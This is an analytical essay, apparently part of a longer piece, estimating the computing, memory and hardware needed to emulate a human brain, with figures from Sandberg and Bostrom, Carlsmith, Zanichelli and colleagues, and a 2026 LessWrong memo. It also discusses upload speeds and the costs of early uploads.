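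Hanson mostly describes a population of uploads, not the first one. In the book he assumes that emulations are cheap to make and works out what would follow. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* places his main scenario "modestly far" into the world after the transition. He expects wages to approach hardware costs by the time about 1,000 people have been scanned. In *Variations*, a later chapter, the first uploads run at about human speed, and the cost of computing falls exponentially over the following era. None of this rules out a first upload that needs a whole data centre.

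Karnofsky expects digital people to be very expensive at first and then much cheaper, because they would cause an explosion in productivity. This argument may be circular, because if running a digital person costs far more than they can earn, few people will pay to run many, and there won't be enough of them to cause the explosion unless the price first falls for some other reason.

The starting price of an emulation depends heavily on how much detail it can leave out. Karnofsky calculated that, at the prices when he wrote, a computer with enough processing power to match a brain's behaviour would cost about $100,000 on a middling estimate and $1 trillion on a high one. Hanson assumes that brains are too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an upload beyond a limited set of tweaks. That same lack of understanding would make it harder to know what a model of a brain can safely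 leave out, so his uploads would have to become cheap mostly through better hardware.

The first upload would need robots less than a population of uploads would. A single upload could earn money by doing computer work, and in 1994 Hanson expected uploads to replace programmers before janitors. But to live without human help, a population of uploads would need robots that could, for years, do everything from mining to mending pipes.

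Legal standing, by contrast, matters most to the first upload. A single upload on someone else's server has to be given the rights that a large, rich population of uploads might be able to demand. Hanson's contract lawyer can borrow money only if the law lets an upload sign for a loan. Hanson warned in 1994 against treating uploads as property or segregating them, because revolts are more common among segregated people. The risk of revolt gives humans a practical reason to grant rights early, but it doesn't oblige them to.

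The assumption about paid work looks less plausible now. The book assumes that uploads would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built human-level AI from scratch, and a review on Bayesian Investor identified this as one of its most uncertain assumptions. Hanson told io9 that, at the rate of progress his colleagues reported, AI would need another two to four centuries to match people at most tasks. Language models already do a good deal of programming and drafting, the kinds of desk work he expected early uploads to do for a living. If AI does that work more cheaply, an upload may never earn enough to cover its hardware costs, however many copies of it there are. Karnofsky instead expects advanced AI to come first and speed up the research that makes digital people possible. Digital people would then arrive sooner, but they would have to compete with that AI for work.

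Which technology comes last would also affect how long uploads stay dependent. If researchers could scan and model a human brain while computing was still expensive, the first uploads might spend decades as rare, costly projects funded by patrons. If that work took longer, computers might already be cheap when the first upload ran, and copying could begin almost at once. Hanson similarly argued in 1994 that delaying uploads would make the eventual change more sudden. Zanichelli and colleagues see brain data as a more fundamental obstacle than computing, which makes the later, more sudden change more plausible, as long as hardware keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

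## How much calculation an emulated human brain needs

The 2008 roadmap's estimates of the processing that a human brain emulation would need, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. If one chip could meet the lowest estimate, meeting the highest would take a million billion of them.

The gap between the estimates comes mostly from differences in what researchers wanted to reproduce, and very little from uncertainty about computers. Some estimated how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does, by any method. Others estimated what it would take to copy the workings of a particular brain, and they disagreed about how small the copied parts have to be.

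### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. For most levels, they estimate the processing required by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update one part and the number of updates per second. Level 3, for example, treats the brain as 100 million groups of neurons with 10^13 connections between them. Performing one operation per connection 100 times a second takes 10^15 FLOP/s.

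| Level | What the model includes | FLOP/s | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in early AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections between them | no estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their impulses and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 |
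| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of groups of joined proteins | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where those groups sit inside the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 |
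| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of each molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

The range of 10^15 to 10^30 covers levels 3 to 9. All of these figures are rough. Multiplying the roadmap's entries for level 4 gives 10^19 rather than 10^18. The figure for level 7 is probably too high because it is based on updating everything in the model 10,000 times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom note elsewhere that gene activity changes over minutes to hours and wouldn't need such short steps.

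Whether an emulation can stop at a given level of detail depends on scale separation, which means that behaviour at a large scale doesn't depend on the details at a smaller one. A computer's logic works the same way whatever the individual electrons in its circuits are doing, so a program can emulate an old computer from its bits alone. In turbulent water, however, small eddies alter large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without computing the small ones too.

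Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a level below which the details stop mattering, and they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Some caution is warranted because experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed by stimulating a single neuron, so very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need detail from level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4. If he was right, level 3, the bottom of the range, is too coarse for an upload because it averages away the individual neurons.

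Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet have a working emulation to experiment on. If so, the first emulation would be the most expensive to run even if the price of computing never changed.

### Matching what a brain can do

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, which does some image processing before it sends signals to the brain. He estimated that a program would need about a billion instructions a second to do the same processing, and scaled this up to the size of the whole brain to get 10^14 instructions a second. Sandberg and Bostrom list this beside two estimates by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Merkle got 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second by also scaling up from the retina, and about 2 × 10^15 by working from the energy that nerve fibres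 use to pass impulses along.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that a full simulation of the brain would need 10^19 calculations a second. According to the summary in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022), he reached this figure by assuming that the brain handles about 10^16 synaptic events a second and that simulating each one takes about 1,000 calculations. But Kurzweil thought 10^16 calculations a second would be enough for a computer to do the same job as every region of the brain, because a program that reproduces what a region does needs far less calculation than a model of all its neurons.

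Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system is a program of that sort. It reproduces the transformations each region performs on sound. According to Rathi, it can follow one speaker among several, as people do at a party, though its speech recognition is basic.

Kurzweil's two figures are easy to confuse. Rathi wrote in December 2021 that, by Kurzweil's calculations, the hardware to simulate the brain already existed, because the Fugaku supercomputer could sustain about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That speed is about 50 times Kurzweil's figure for matching the brain's functions, but a twentieth of his figure for simulating it.

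The most thorough estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* In one method, he estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 impulses arrive at the brain's synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He compared this with figures scaled up from the retina and from artificial networks that recognise images, and with the physical limits on how much computing the brain's energy supply could support. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software.

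Carlsmith's figure doesn't settle how much computing an upload needs, because it assumes the right software. A program that performs tasks as well as a person needn't have any particular person's memories or work the way a brain does. To run an upload at 10^15 FLOP/s, somebody would have to work out the efficient program that the brain's cells carry out. Brain emulation is attractive largely because it might let people skip that step by using extra computing to make up for what they don't understand. In Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme, coarser models likewise need less computing but much more understanding.

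Emulating an old computer involves a similar choice about how much detail to simulate. A program can reproduce what the processor does with each instruction, which takes far less computation than simulating the electronics inside it and usually gives the same output. But Sandberg and Bostrom note that simulating the electronics in detail may be the only way to reproduce an analogue video effect correctly. Nobody knows whether reproducing a human memory would require a similarly detailed simulation of the brain.

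Karnofsky's $100,000 computer likewise could do a person's work if somebody wrote the software. A computer that could emulate that person's brain might cost far more.

### The 2025 operation count

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated how much computation emulating a brain would take by counting the operations in the equations of two models. The more detailed model, which they describe as moderately complex, divides every neuron into five compartments. Each compartment follows equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to explain how a squid's giant nerve fibre produces an impulse.

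The Hodgkin-Huxley model treats a patch of cell membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, with channels that let charged atoms through. Its voltage V changes according to

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L),

where C is the capacitance and I is the incoming current. The other terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. Each g sets how easily a current flows when its channels are fully open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n, which run from 0 to 1, describe how far the channels' gates have opened.

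When the voltage rises far enough, sodium gates open and push it higher, and then slower potassium gates open and bring it back down. The equations therefore produce the whole shape of the impulse, which a leaky integrate-and-fire model leaves out.

In a neuron model with five compartments, the voltage can differ between the cell body and its branches, where a neuron does some of its processing. Current flows between neighbouring compartments. Real neurons have far more complicated shapes, but two to five compartments may be enough to capture the main interactions between the cell body and the branches in many situations.

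The 2025 report uses Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram's model of synapses, in which each synapse has a limited stock of the chemical that carries its signal. The model's three variables are how much of the stock is available, the fraction of this that the next impulse will release, and the resulting current in the receiving cell. If each impulse releases half of what is available, the first releases 50% of the full stock, a second arriving straight afterwards releases 25%, and a third releases 12.5%. The stock recovers if no impulses arrive for a while. In some synapses the fraction released grows with each impulse, so the signal gets stronger at first.

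*Data Repository* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2026), the collection of figures behind the report, estimates that an emulation needs 3.45 million FLOP/s for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse. At 10,000 steps a second, that is 345 operations per step for a neuron and 8 for a synapse.

| Part | FLOP/s for each | Number | Total FLOP/s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3.45 million | 86 billion | 3.0 × 10^17 | 2% |
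| Synapses | 80,000 | 170 trillion | 1.36 × 10^19 | 98% |
| Whole brain | | | 1.4 × 10^19 | 100% |

Simulating a neuron takes 43 times as much computation as simulating a synapse, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, so making the neurons more realistic adds fairly little to the total. Using fifty compartments per neuron instead of five would raise it by about a fifth. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model might need hundreds, and 500 would roughly triple the total. Mistakes about synapses matter more. If a brain has 260 to 520 trillion of them, as Schons's comments imply, the total rises to between 2 and 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

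A model with ion channels and compartments belongs at level 5 of the roadmap, where Sandberg and Bostrom's figure is 10^22. Their figure is so much higher than the 2025 model's mainly because they gave every synapse its own compartment, for a total of 10^15 compartments, while the 2025 model has only 430 billion.

The report's simpler model is meant as a lower bound. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and each impulse produces a current in the receiving cell that rises and fades the same way every time. Each neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need at most about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the figure for the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

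Synapses again account for most of the calculation. If each took one operation per step, they would need 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s in total. Scaling up the report's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s for a simple mouse model gives a lower figure of about 10^17, since a mouse has roughly a thousandth as many synapses as a person. By these rough estimates, the simpler model needs between a hundredth and a tenth of the calculation that the more detailed one does. Event-driven simulation could reduce both figures a great deal.

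### What the count leaves out

Neither model includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses on which memory depends. An upload without it could think and react but couldn't form lasting new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect such an upload to be severely confused, like a patient with amnesia. Both models also omit neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave, and glial cells, which support neurons and affect some of their signals.

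An addition to the model raises the total substantially only if it requires extra calculations for every synapse at short intervals. If learning takes 100 operations each time an impulse reaches a synapse, and each synapse receives one impulse a second on average, then 170 trillion synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 0.1% of the total. A learning rule that tracked the calcium level inside every synapse from moment to moment would need much more computation, and might double the total or more.

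Modeling the chemistry inside synapses could raise the figure further. Biologists have identified about 200 substances involved in changing a synapse's strength, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, though many of them may be redundant. If a model tracked all 200 in every synapse, using ten operations for each, updating them once a second would add only 2% to the total, but updating them at every 0.1-millisecond step would multiply the total by about 250. The extra computation therefore depends mainly on how fast the relevant reactions are.

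Neuromodulators seem to need less calculation, because they spread through the fluid between cells and a model could track their concentrations on a grid. Dividing the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide would give about 1.4 trillion cubes, fewer than one for every hundred synapses. The roadmap's figure is a million times larger, but it doesn't match the roadmap's own formula. A human brain has roughly as many glial cells as neurons, so treating each one as an extra five-compartment neuron would add about 2% to the calculation. If glial cells turned out to adjust each synapse separately and quickly, they would add far more.

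Simulating the upload's surroundings would add little to the total calculation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that convincing sights, sounds and sensations would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of the 2025 figure for the brain. jbash allowed an extra 50% for a body and surroundings, which looks much too high.

### Is a model of the circuits enough?

Michael Andregg, whose company Fathom Radiant builds optical computers, thinks that running a human brain may be less demanding than people assume. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, he thinks this is especially likely if simulating the brain's circuits is enough. His argument depends on that condition, so it needs separate evidence that the finer details don't matter.

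It seems that a model of a neuron can leave out most of the physics and still reproduce most of the behaviour. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compared how many features of real neurons' firing various models could reproduce. His own two-equation model reproduced 21 features with 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduced 19 with 1,200. The reduction in computation may be smaller in practice, since Zanichelli and colleagues cite later work in which accurate runs of Izhikevich's model took hundreds or thousands of operations.

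Researchers in San Diego have also connected artificial neurons to living neurons from a lobster. When a network like this receives an input, it first fires chaotically and then settles into a stable pattern. Rathi describes how the artificial neurons joined in this activity. But both results concern how neurons fire over short periods, so they are weak evidence about whether simplified neurons would learn as a person's own neurons do over many years.

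Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that a wiring diagram can't capture a mind. In the roundworm, neuromodulators affect every neuron and every synapse. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In people, drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. So two brains with identical wiring can be in different psychological states.

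Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. The mind may depend on processes below the level of neurons, in which case an emulation needs far more data than its supporters hope. Or consciousness may depend on the biological material itself, in which case no amount of calculation would make an upload conscious. Mandelbaum doesn't claim to know that the material matters. But he suspects that a mind without feelings might have no motives, so the upload wouldn't do anything on its own, however powerful its computer was.

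Mandelbaum's argument from drugs works against the claim that a wiring diagram is enough, but it is weaker against the models people propose to run. A sedative changes many neurons in similar ways, and a program could represent that by adjusting those neurons' settings, such as the conductances in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. So the effects of drugs show that chemistry matters, but not that a model must follow individual molecules. Most of the roadmap's levels lie between a wiring diagram and a molecule-by-molecule copy, and the argument doesn't determine which of them would be detailed enough.

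His examples do point to a serious problem with learning. Antidepressants change how people respond emotionally, and some sedatives prevent new memories from forming, so changes in brain chemistry can affect how a person develops. If an upload's learning rules were slightly wrong, it might start out as the right person and gradually become someone else.

### Making a cheaper copy of the copy

Even if an emulation must start out detailed, people may be able to simplify it later. AI developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique they call distillation. People could try the same with a brain emulation by running the detailed version, recording what it does and training a smaller network to imitate it. If the smaller network needed only Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the calculation required would fall by a factor of about 14,000.

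An emulation would provide much better training data than a living brain, because its operators could read the state of every simulated neuron at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues note that networks trained purely on brain recordings need enormous amounts of data. Even for the roundworm, a highly predictive model would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

How much of the person survived would depend on what the network was trained to imitate. A network trained only on the upload's words and actions might invent memories, as the language model trained on a diary would. Training a separate network on the activity of each brain region would be safer, because engineers could replace one region at a time and check that the others still received the same signals. This assumes that the brain divides fairly cleanly into regions, which may not be true at the level of detail that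 matters.

A person's memories might fit into a much smaller model. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments that people learn roughly two bits per waking second. Sandberg and Bostrom list his total as 1.5 × 10^9 bits, or less than 200 megabytes, while a level 4 emulation needs 8,000 terabytes. But Landauer was estimating only what people remember, which leaves out much of what makes them who they are, and he gave no way to find those bits among the synapses.

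Long-term change would be the hardest thing to distil. A network could be trained to predict how the person responds over a few seconds using millions of short recordings from copies running side by side. Training it to predict how their beliefs change over a year would require recordings of whole years. Each simulated year would cost about $350 million on the estimate for 20,000 rented GPUs. At the speed of the Fudan team's model, it would take 120 years to run. A person would also have to live through those years to produce the training data.

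Operators might settle for a less faithful copy, since an upload that cost less to run would be less likely to need a patron to fund it. They would then decide how much of the person to keep, unless the upload had a legal right to refuse.

### What experiments on small animals could settle

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend finding out which details matter in worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish before attempting a mammal. Researchers would record the activity of one animal's neurons, then map its wiring and molecules. They could then build several models of that animal, for example with and without neuromodulators, and see which best predicted the recorded activity. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest starting from the most detailed model possible and simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes.

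A test called ZAPBench already does part of this for larval zebrafish. A model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons and must predict the next 30. Prediction alone isn't a sufficient test, because models with quite different settings can fit the same recordings. A stricter test would use light to switch chosen neurons on or off in the living animal and check whether the model responds to the same change in the same way.

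If integrate-and-fire neurons predicted a fly's activity and behaviour as well as Hodgkin-Huxley neurons did, the report's simpler model would look more realistic for humans. If both kinds failed until researchers added the chemistry of each synapse, a human emulation might need a model closer to the roadmap's level 6, which requires up to 10^25 FLOP/s.

A failed model would be harder to interpret, because its data might be wrong even if its level of detail was right. According to Carboncopies, there have been few validated attempts to reconstruct what a circuit does from images of its structure. Researchers can practise on an artificial brain. A program called NETMORPH grows a network of virtual neurons, and researchers can cut it into virtual slices, try to reconstruct the network from them, and compare the reconstruction with the original. If the reconstruction is accurate but a model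 of a real animal still fails, missing detail becomes a more likely explanation.

Flies and worms can't show how much detail it takes to preserve a person, since much less of their brains' function comes from learning. A trained mouse would be a better test. Researchers could teach it a maze, emulate its brain and place the emulation in a simulated copy of the maze. If the emulation took the right turns without further training, at least one memory would have survived. Researchers could then remove detail from the model until the emulation could no longer find its way through the maze.

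## Memory, communication between chips, and speed

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s they count for a human brain with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI built for AI. A program that did the 2025 calculation exactly as counted would run a single upload there at about a ninetieth of human speed, even though the cluster's theoretical peak of over 10^20 FLOP/s is apparently enough to run seven uploads at once.

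Part of the gap comes from how manufacturers state a chip's speed, and the rest comes from memory. Most of an H100's peak speed comes from its tensor cores, circuits that multiply large grids of numbers. They suit language models, whose grids are full, but a grid of the connections between the brain's 86 billion neurons would be almost entirely empty, because each neuron has only about 2,000 synapses. djbinder's LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) therefore counts only the H100's ordinary arithmetic circuits, which manage 67 trillion FLOP/s, roughly a fifteenth of the peak. At that rate, the calculation alone needs 209,000 H100s, twice as many as Colossus had.

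### The memory wall

Engineers have sped up calculation much more than they have sped up fetching data from memory, and they call the growing gap the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak calculation speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

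Memory capacity has grown more slowly than computing speed, too. In 2004 Japan's Earth Simulator could do 41 trillion FLOP/s and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, does 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). It is about 42,400 times as fast as the Earth Simulator but has only 540 times as much memory.

This slows brain simulations more than many other programs because they do so few calculations with each number they fetch. The 2025 synapse model does 8 operations per step. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, as djbinder assumes, an H100 could do about 360 operations in the time it takes to fetch one synapse's data, so its arithmetic circuits would be idle about 98% of the time.

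If the trends continue, faster chips won't soon solve the problem. Calculation speed would improve a thousandfold in about 13 years, but memory bandwidth would take about 29 years to improve as much.

### Updating every synapse at every step

The number of chips an emulation needs is the largest of three numbers:

N = max(sF/f, M/m, sB/b).

F is the calculation needed per second at human speed, M is the memory the model occupies, and B is the data the chips must move in and out of memory per second at human speed. One chip provides f, m and b of these, respectively, and s is the upload's speed relative to a living person's. M doesn't depend on s, because an upload running at half speed has just as many synapses.

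A clock-driven simulation needs far more H100s to read its synapses fast enough than to store them. Each synapse takes 16 bytes, enough for four four-byte numbers. One identifies the neuron on the other side of the synapse, and the other three record the synapse's strength and recent history. At that size, 170 trillion synapses occupy 2.7 petabytes and fill the memory of 34,000 H100s. But the program must read all of them 10,000 times a second, or 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 reads about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so the emulation needs 9 million of them. That is half of all the AI computing hardware in the world at the end of 2025, by the estimate djbinder uses.

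An H100 takes about 27 milliseconds to read all of its memory, but this method requires it to do so in 0.1 milliseconds. An emulation on 34,000 chips would therefore run at about 1/270 of human speed. Using 270 times as many chips would bring it up to human speed, but each chip's memory would be almost empty.

The memo reduces the 9 million to 900,000 by assuming that better use of nearby data cuts the traffic tenfold. It gives no source for that factor, but a tenfold cut looks achievable. If an impulse takes a millisecond to travel between two neurons, the program can already determine which impulses will reach a synapse during the next millisecond. It can therefore fetch the synapse's data once, compute ten steps and write the data back.

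### Updating a synapse only when an impulse arrives

Most of this traffic is wasted on updating synapses where no impulse has arrived. By djbinder's estimate, cortical neurons fire one to five times a second on average, so a typical synapse receives no impulse in at least 9,995 of its 10,000 updates each second.

An event-driven program skips these updates. It can do so because a synapse left alone changes in a predictable way. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, if an impulse leaves a synapse with a fraction x₀ of its chemical stock, then after a time Δ with no further impulses the fraction is

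x = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−Δ/τ),

where τ sets how fast the stock recovers. If half the stock is left, τ is half a second and the next impulse arrives a second later, the formula gives 93%. A clock-driven program would take 10,000 small steps to get nearly the same answer.

By the memo's count, each arriving impulse takes about 100 operations, most of them to compute the exponentials. At one impulse per second per synapse, the synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1/800 of the clock-driven figure. The neurons still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, because the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no comparable shortcut and the program must keep stepping through them.

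The neurons' level of detail matters much more in an event-driven simulation, where neurons account for about 95% of the calculation, compared with 2% in a clock-driven one. Using fifty compartments per neuron instead of five would multiply the event-driven total by more than nine but add only about a fifth to the clock-driven total.

In theory, the event-driven method reduces the whole calculation 44-fold. Real programs save less, because GPUs are fastest when they read neighbouring memory locations together, and a neuron's outgoing synapses may be scattered. In published tests of one simulator, this made event-driven synapses about three times less efficient. Delivering impulses between thousands of chips could reduce the saving by another factor of two to five, but djbinder found no published measurements at that scale. The memo's overall estimate is a 10- to 50-fold saving.

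Zanichelli and colleagues add that the saving shrinks in densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once, because tracking the impulses then takes a lot of work. Most GPU software for simulating brains also lacks event-driven tools. Neuroscientists have only recently begun to use GPUs on a large scale, whereas AI companies have spent a decade learning to spread work across them.

### Where the 20,000 chips come from

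If the emulation updates a synapse only when an impulse reaches it, memory capacity becomes the main limit. In a memo, djbinder concludes that a human upload running in real time needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the central estimate. djbinder says that the ideas in the memo are the author's own, but that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the hardware calculation.

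Learning doubles the data for each synapse to 32 bytes, for a total of 5.4 petabytes. Storing many of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 44,000 H100s. Deleting the weakest synapses then reduces it to 2 petabytes in the central case and 1 petabyte in the optimistic one. Those would fill 25,000 and 12,500 chips, which the memo rounds down to 20,000 and 10,000.

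The table, recalculated from the memo's assumptions, shows how many chips are needed to run the emulation in real time before any synapses are deleted. The event-driven columns include learning and assume half precision and one impulse per second.

| | Clock-driven demand | H100s | Event-driven demand | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 209,000 | 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 10,000 |
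| Memory capacity | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 27,000 petabytes per second | 9 million | 11 petabytes per second | 12,000 to 36,000 |

The memo's event-driven figure of about 5,000 chips for calculation is too low because the memo counts the benefit of half precision twice, by halving the amount of calculation and then doubling the speed of the chip. Counting it once gives about 10,000 chips.

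The memo's claim that bandwidth stops being a limit depends on memory running at full speed. At that speed, 3,600 H100s could move 11 petabytes a second. But the memo estimates that scattered reading and writing achieves only 10% to 30% of full speed, which raises the number of H100s needed to between 12,000 and 36,000. That number triples if neurons fire three times a second instead of once.

The central estimate depends on deleting roughly two in every five synapses. The memo acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after that. An upload faces a further risk, because later learning may have strengthened some of the weak synapses that were deleted. The upload might behave normally at first but learn differently afterwards.

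Without the deletions, an estimate based on real software is close to the memo's pessimistic case. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte chip of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. At the same number of synapses per gigabyte, 170 trillion synapses would need about 54,000 H100s. The researchers chose that load so that the network could scale to the whole machine, and a chip might hold somewhat more.

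So 20,000 H100s is an optimistic estimate, and about 50,000 is safer if the upload is to keep all its synapses. With Schons's higher synapse count, both numbers would rise by at least half and could triple.

Modelling slow chemistry could increase the memory needed far more than the amount of calculation. Storing four bytes for each of the 200 or so substances that help to change a synapse's strength would take 800 bytes per synapse. The model would then occupy about 140 petabytes and fill the memory of 1.8 million H100s.

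### Slower memory and newer chips

The memo assumes that all the synapse data must be in the fast memory attached to the accelerator chips. Servers also have ordinary memory, which is cheaper and larger but slower. Golosio and colleagues moved some of the tables that direct impulses between chips into ordinary memory, while keeping the synapses in fast memory. This let much larger networks fit but made them slower to build and run.

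Moving every synapse would probably rule out real time. A server processor might have a terabyte of ordinary memory and read it at very roughly half a terabyte a second. About 3,500 such processors could hold the 3.5 petabytes, perhaps with some accelerators to update the neurons. With scattered access, they might run the upload at something like a thirtieth of human speed, so a day of its life would take a month. Far more organisations could host it, because many more of them own a few thousand ordinary processors than own 20,000 H100s.

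A mixed arrangement might preserve more of the speed. Some neurons fire much less often than others, so a program could keep their outgoing synapses in ordinary memory and those of busier neurons in fast memory. But with half the data in ordinary memory, the upload would still need about 10,000 H100s for calculation, and possibly more for bandwidth.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so 12,000 of them could hold 3.5 petabytes and 7,000 could hold the central estimate of 2 petabytes. But the calculation still needs about 10,000 H100s' worth of ordinary arithmetic. Unless the newer chip does this arithmetic substantially faster than an H100, 7,000 of them would run the upload at less than human speed. Each would also have to move about three times as much data as one of the 20,000 H100s. Once each chip has enough memory, calculation and bandwidth again determine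 the size of the machine.

El Capitan has enough fast memory to hold the whole model, which takes up about 5.4 petabytes with learning included and at full precision. So an existing supercomputer could probably store a human upload of this kind, if somebody had the data to make one. Whether it could run the upload at a useful speed depends on how well its chips communicate.

### How fast an upload could run

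djbinder thinks an upload could run at up to about five times human speed. The estimate starts from the neurons, which the program must update at every step. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, one step takes about 1.5 billion operations. An H100 can do about 130 trillion a second at half precision, so the step takes about 11 microseconds.

Each step represents 100 microseconds of brain activity, so chips running in real time have 100 microseconds to compute it. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the synapses and communication after the 11 needed for the neurons. At ten times human speed they have 10, which is too little time to compute even the neurons.

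Five times human speed looks too high. At full precision, the neurons alone would take 22 microseconds, more than the 20 available. The whole event-driven calculation needs about 10,000 H100s to run in real time, so 20,000 could run it at about twice human speed.

Memory bandwidth gives a similar limit. In the memo's central case, about 97 trillion synapses remain after the deletions. If each receives an average of one impulse per second, and each impulse requires moving 64 bytes, running at human speed takes 6.2 petabytes per second. If scattered access achieves 10% to 30% of peak bandwidth, 20,000 H100s can move 6 to 18 petabytes per second, enough for about one to three times human speed. At an average of three impulses per second, the range falls to about 0.3 to 1 times human speed.

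Sending impulses between chips also limits speed. If a program distributed neurons among the chips at random, a neuron's 2,000 or so synapses would be on about 1,900 different chips, and each chip would send about 8 billion messages a second. At four bytes per message, that is 33 gigabytes a second, while a fast data-centre link carries about 50. Random placement would therefore leave little capacity to run the emulation faster than real time.

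Placing connected neurons on the same chip would greatly reduce communication between chips. Golosio and colleagues point out that many cortical connections extend only a few hundred micrometres and that few neurons reach distant regions. But users of their software have to decide which neurons go on which chip, and the best arrangement depends on the machine's wiring.

An upload would probably run at about human speed on 20,000 H100s, if they could run it in real time at all. That weakens Caplan's estimate of a 40% yearly risk and McCluskey's doubts about oversight, because both men assumed much faster uploads. If an upload runs at no more than three times human speed and its owner checks on it once a day, it experiences at most three days between checks.

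More chips could make an upload faster. With 200,000 chips, updating the neurons would take only about 1 microsecond per step, and the time signals take to cross the machine would start to matter. The memo puts a network round trip at about a microsecond. If all the chips had to synchronise at every step, this delay would limit the upload to 100 times human speed, however fast the chips calculated. They could synchronise less often if neurons whose signals take less than a millisecond to reach each other shared a chip. Exchanging impulses once per millisecond of brain time would raise the limit to about 1,000 times human speed.

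The typical upload in Hanson's book runs at that speed, which would be possible only if everything except communication took no time. His upper limit of a million times human speed looks impossible in a machine the size of a building. At that speed, a millisecond of the upload's time lasts a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. An upload that fast would need a machine not much bigger than a brain, which nobody knows how to build. It would therefore be hard to run the very fast upload in the case for independence on the large machine in the case for dependence.

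### What large simulations have managed

The largest brain simulation so far is the Fudan team's, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022 preprint). It has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and it ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each.

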